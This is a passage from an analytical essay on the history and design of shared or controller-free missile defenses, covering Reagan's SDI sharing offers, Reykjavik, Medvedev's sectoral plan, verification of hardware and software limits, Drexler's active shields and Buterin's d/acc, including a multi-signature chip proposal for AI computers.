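Reagan preferred sharing the shield to limiting what it could do. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he told his advisers in June 1986 that Soviet leaders opposed SDI because they genuinely believed the United States wanted to be able to strike first. He proposed that each side invite the other to watch its tests, that neither deploy a shield until they had agreed to cut their missiles, and that whichever side succeeded share the system with the other. He wanted to share it eventually with "all responsible nations of the world".

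Reagan made the offer to Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take it seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, so sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think the president knew what the project contained.

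Gorbachev was inferring intentions from conduct, and American records show that he was largely right about the government, though probably not about Reagan. In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, suggested that the two countries jointly control defenses in space. In July 1986, Poindexter told Reagan in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets* that officials had rejected the idea because they feared that the Soviet Union could secretly disable such a system or learn enough to defeat it. Among other things, they wanted any other plan to fit existing American policy on transferring technology, the policy Gorbachev complained about.

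In early 1987 Reagan went further and proposed an "international SDI" that would hit any ballistic missile, whoever fired it, with an international group to monitor the work. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record the reaction. Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser, thought the Soviets would try to fill the group with people they could influence. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to stress that the offer was to share the benefits, not the technology. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said that Europe still needed nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. When Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan emphatically said no and that it would "press forward" without it.

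That answer shows how far the proposal was from shared control. If the United States would build the shield anyway, Soviet leaders could join or stay out, but they could not stop it. They therefore had reason to prepare for a shield over which they would have no say.

The end of the Cold War produced a more modest plan. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a global defense, and in June he and George H. W. Bush agreed to develop the concept of a Global Protection System. Their joint statement (George H. W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992) covered a shared early-warning center, cooperation on technology and possible changes to existing treaties. They limited the system to protection against small missile attacks, so both countries' large arsenals could still have deterred an attack. Officials met several times that year, but the talks lapsed after Bill Clinton took office. In 2000 Clinton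 and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint early-warning center in Moscow, but it never opened.

### What happens when two states hold the keys

A state can promise to consult its rival, or it can make the rival's consent physically necessary. Around 1960 the British air force operated American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. If two rivals ran a shield in a similar way, the effect would depend on the rule for firing.

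| Rule | Missiles fired by A or B | Missiles fired by a third state |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B can order the shield to fire | Each can block the other's retaliation | Stopped |
| A and B must both agree | Not stopped, because the attacker refuses | Stopped, if both agree in time |
| The shield fires at every missile, and nobody can prevent it | Stopped | Stopped |

Requiring both rivals to agree before the shield is used addresses the claim that everything depends on one controller. Neither rival can use the shield to block the other's retaliation, so both keep their deterrents. But the shield also can't protect either rival from an attack by the other, which may be the threat they fear most. It amounts to a joint defense against smaller powers, and those powers would have good reason to object.

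Both officers would also have to act quickly, because interceptors in orbit may have only a minute or so to reach a rising missile. That is too little time for two governments to confer, but they could agree in advance on a list of launch sites and have the shield fire automatically at anything rising from one of them. Each side would then need a way to withdraw its consent, and by doing so either could leave both undefended at a bad moment.

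Requiring more keys to operate the shield makes misuse harder but failure more likely. Suppose five states each hold a key, and each independently responds in time 95 percent of the time. If all five must agree, the shield works only 77 percent of the time, even when everyone wants it to. If three are enough, it works more than 99.8 percent of the time, but any three can then use it against the other two. Nitze's fear that one side would pack the controlling group applies to any such vote.

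Reagan's rule was that the shield would fire at every missile, whoever launched it. Neither side could then strike with missiles, either first or in retaliation. But as Adelman saw, this would favor the side with the stronger army. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter the larger Soviet forces in Central Europe, so even a perfectly impartial shield would have made Western Europe easier to invade.

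In November 2010, Russian President Dmitry Medvedev proposed dividing missile defense by territory. Under his plan, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Defense* (2011), Russia would intercept missiles heading for Europe from the east and southeast, and NATO would intercept those heading for Russia from the west. If each could rely on the other, neither would need interceptors that reached over the other's land. NATO refused in June 2011. Its secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), said the alliance could not "outsource" its defense to non-members. He offered two separate systems that would exchange information.

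Each side was asking the other to depend on it. Under Medvedev's plan, part of Europe would have relied on Russia to stop an attack, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, few Europeans would regret refusing. Under NATO's plan, Russia would have relied on Western assurances about a system that was to include more than 500 interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls*. *Epilogue on joint missile defense*, a commentary in Russia in Global Affairs, noted that neither NATO nor Russia was willing to cede sovereignty over its defenses.

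### What inspectors could confirm

The United States also offered to let Russian officials closely examine the shield's technical abilities. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the Kremlin was unimpressed and kept asking for legal guarantees. The usefulness of such an examination would have depended on whether the shield's limits were in its hardware or software.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a country's hardware without its help. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored the ABM Treaty with their own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, and this one met neither requirement. The Soviet government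 admitted in 1989 that it was a violation and later tore it down. The treaty gave the Americans early warning, since they found the radar years before anyone could have used it.

Under the 1997 agreements, each country would also have told the others how many of the faster systems it planned to own, how large the interceptors were and how fast they had flown in tests. It would have announced tests in advance and could have invited others to watch. An observer can check some of this information, because a rocket's size and fuel limit its speed.

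Inspectors can detect hidden hardware by checking a small sample of interceptors. Suppose a country builds 5,600 interceptors and secretly gives 500 of them a sensor that can find satellites. An inspector who opens 50 at random before launch has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the sensors. But if the interceptors need only a software update to attack satellites, the inspector may find nothing, because the owner can send the update by radio once they are in orbit. In 2008, the U.S. Navy turned a missile interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon by changing only its software.

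Reagan's advisers saw this problem in their own plan. In *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense* (February 1987), Carlucci wrote that an international body could fire test missiles to confirm that nobody had "rigged" the system. But to be properly assured, the Soviets would probably need access to its computer programs, which they could use to work out how to defeat it, and even the tests might reveal too much.

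Carlucci treated this as a drawback, and for a shield meant to stop Soviet missiles it was. But a rival that relies on retaliation wants to know that its missiles would get through, so better inspection methods cannot reassure it without showing that the shield can be beaten. A country can reassure a rival without undermining its shield only when the shield is aimed at someone else. The United States could show Russia how a defense against North Korea works without losing much, provided Russia didn't pass the details on.

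Cryptography might make software easier to check. The parties could agree on a program and compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. A chip in each interceptor could be designed to run only a program with that hash. Inspectors would have to make sure that the chip worked this way and that no second computer could bypass it. This would be hard, but they would be checking hardware rather than software.

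A shield could run an approved program and still receive false data. Carlucci noted that the shared shield would depend on American early-warning satellites to guide its interceptors. The United States could therefore have protected its own missiles by not reporting their launch, without changing the program that Soviet inspectors had approved. To prevent this, each party would need its own sensors, and the program would need a rule for handling disagreements between them. Letting any party's sensors trigger the shield would make false alarms more common, but requiring agreement would let an attacker prevent it from firing by not reporting its own launch.

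How well a limit binds later controllers depends partly on how much warning others get before it is abandoned. The ABM Treaty allowed either party to leave after six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States broke ground for a test site in Alaska a few days later. The first interceptor went into its silo there in July 2004, so Russia had more than two and a half years' warning. A later controller could abandon a software limit in minutes and might not tell anyone.

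A designer could remove the radio link and fix the program permanently before launch. This would bind every later controller, but nobody could then correct a flaw or adapt to new decoys. A rival could also take as long as it liked to find a way through. For AI systems, Hickey suggests that states restrict particular weapon platforms, drawing on the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The same approach suits a shield because new software cannot make an interceptor hit a target if it lacks the speed or sensor to do so.

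### Leaving rivals able to retaliate

The claim that states prepare for what others could do is strongest when a mistake would be fatal. A rival whose ability to retaliate is secure can tolerate much more uncertainty about a shield. The shield's owner can help by keeping it small enough that the rival would still have a deterrent even if the owner used it in the most threatening way.

Suppose a rival expects 300 warheads to survive any first strike and wants 100 to get through. It can tolerate 200 interceptors even if it assumes every one will hit. A state with 10 surviving warheads cannot tolerate any interceptors. The shield's owner therefore has to limit its interceptors to the number that the weakest state it wants to reassure can tolerate, and it may have built the shield to defend against an even weaker state.

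Such a limit would be fairly easy to see for interceptors in orbit. In the earlier example, 5,600 interceptors could stop only about four of the 110 missiles in a Chinese silo field if China launched them together. To stop all 110, the United States would need about 154,000 interceptors. If each rocket carried 50, that would take nearly 3,000 more launches, or about eight years at one a day. China could count the satellites and would have years to respond.

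The margin is smaller after a first strike. If only 10 of the 110 missiles survived and China launched them together, about six would get through. If only four survived, perhaps none would. The owner could also bunch its satellites so that more of them passed over China at a chosen moment, though this would leave visible gaps elsewhere. Counting satellites would reassure China about its missiles but not about its own satellites, which 5,600 interceptors might also be able to attack. A shield limited enough to give China even this partial reassurance would protect Americans against only a handful of missiles.

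At Reykjavik, Reagan offered a different way to leave the Soviet Union a deterrent. If both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles, a shield would have none to stop, but each country would keep its bombers and cruise missiles. He argued that these were too slow for a surprise attack. They could still be used to retaliate, as long as nobody built good defenses against them. Golden Dome is also meant to stop cruise missiles and other air attacks, so it would block the retaliation that Reagan's proposal left possible.

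Gorbachev countered that both countries should keep the ABM Treaty for ten years and, according to another Office of the Historian note, confine any space-based parts of a missile defense to laboratories during that period. Neither side could then have deployed a shield while the other was cutting its missiles. Reagan asked why the world should live for another ten years under the threat of nuclear weapons. His question was fair, because giving a rival time also makes one's own people wait for protection. However, his advisers did not expect to decide on deployment for another five or six years, so Gorbachev's terms would have added less than ten years to the wait.

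### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines built atom by atom, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler tried to design an "active shield", an automated system that protects without threatening and that nobody commands. His main concern was microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread like germs. The shield he imagined would use similar machines to attack them, somewhat as white blood cells attack germs.

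Drexler also applied the idea to missiles. He accepted that most space defenses could attack an opponent's satellites or stop it from reaching orbit. But he thought engineers could build a system that fired only at massive launches, could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, and operated without daily orders from any general. It would make space dangerous for any large attack, much as a mountain range once protected the countries on both sides of it.

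On this account, the outcome does not depend on a controller's choice. The shield's trigger threshold also affects deterrence. Suppose the shield fires only when it detects at least 500 missiles within ten minutes, and each missile carries one warhead. A first strike with 1,000 missiles would set it off, but a retaliation with the 100 that survived would not. An ordinary leaky shield has the opposite effect, because it works much better against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike.

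A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the victim's weapons at once, so an attacker would struggle to stay under the limit by firing 400 missiles at a time. The first 400 would warn the victim to launch whatever it had left. Retaliation can be effective even if the missiles arrive in small groups. The rule therefore comes close to separating attack from retaliation by their pattern, without anyone having to judge motives. It fails if missiles carry many warheads, because 400 missiles with ten warheads each could disarm a rival without triggering the shield.

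The design would give up all protection against small attacks, letting through a North Korean missile, an accidental launch or even a strike with 499 missiles. It would also be extremely expensive. Stopping 500 missiles fired together from one region would take 700,000 interceptors, at the earlier ratio of 1,400 in orbit for each one within reach.

Drexler's shield also shifts the problem of control to whoever writes its rules, supplies its sensors and launches replacements. Rivals would need to know that it had no rules beyond the published ones. A hidden instruction to ignore one country's missiles would turn the impartial shield into the most dangerous kind. An active shield against replicators would raise the same doubt more severely, because its machines would have to operate inside every country, and outsiders would have to be certain that the machines could recognize nothing but replicators.

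### d/acc and defenses without a controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts any central controller. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or speeding up technologies that favor defense. The "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He hoped people could protect themselves from pandemics, cyberattacks and other dangers without handing power to a world government or a single dominant company. He cited Switzerland's mountains as an example of how terrain that is easy to defend can help freedom survive.

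His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. Like the bars on Jervis's window, most of these protect whoever has them and do nothing to anyone else. They remove the first premise more completely than any treaty has, because an air filter cannot disable a missile. Rivals have little need to verify who controls the filter or what a later government might want.

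Even so, passive protection can help an attacker. A government with a secret vaccine could release the disease and spare its own population. It could not do so if everyone had the vaccine. Reagan expressed the same idea when he told Gorbachev that technology open to everyone would threaten no one, according to another National Security Archive document. He could not credibly promise to open SDI to everyone, but a laboratory can publish a vaccine's formula, and no later government can take it back. The same is true of a published fix for a software flaw. A state that reports every flaw it finds protects its rivals too, but gives up the chance to use those flaws for spying or attack.

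Shelters have almost no offensive use by themselves, but Jervis classed them as mainly offensive when two rivals rely on the threat of retaliation to deter each other. A very large program of shelters and protected food supplies could therefore alarm a nuclear rival, although it would have to work remarkably well before the leaders of the country that built it felt safe enough to start a war.

Under d/acc, defenders give up the ability to stop an attacker at a distance. Filters and vaccines can make a pandemic far less deadly, and secure software can keep an intruder out, but none of these can intercept a missile or shut down a weapons laboratory abroad. People who think some dangers must be stopped at their source will find d/acc inadequate.

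In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered a stronger measure for advanced AI. Large AI computers would contain a chip that lets them keep running only if three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would apply to every computer, so the bodies could not approve one country's machines and switch off another's.

Interceptors could in principle carry a similar chip. The three bodies that sign could not disable only one country's share of the shield, and if any of them refused to sign, the whole system would shut down within a week. A state planning an attack might therefore persuade one of them to refuse. Every country would lose the shield at the same time, but they would know that someone had switched it off, and the other countries would have a few days to prepare.
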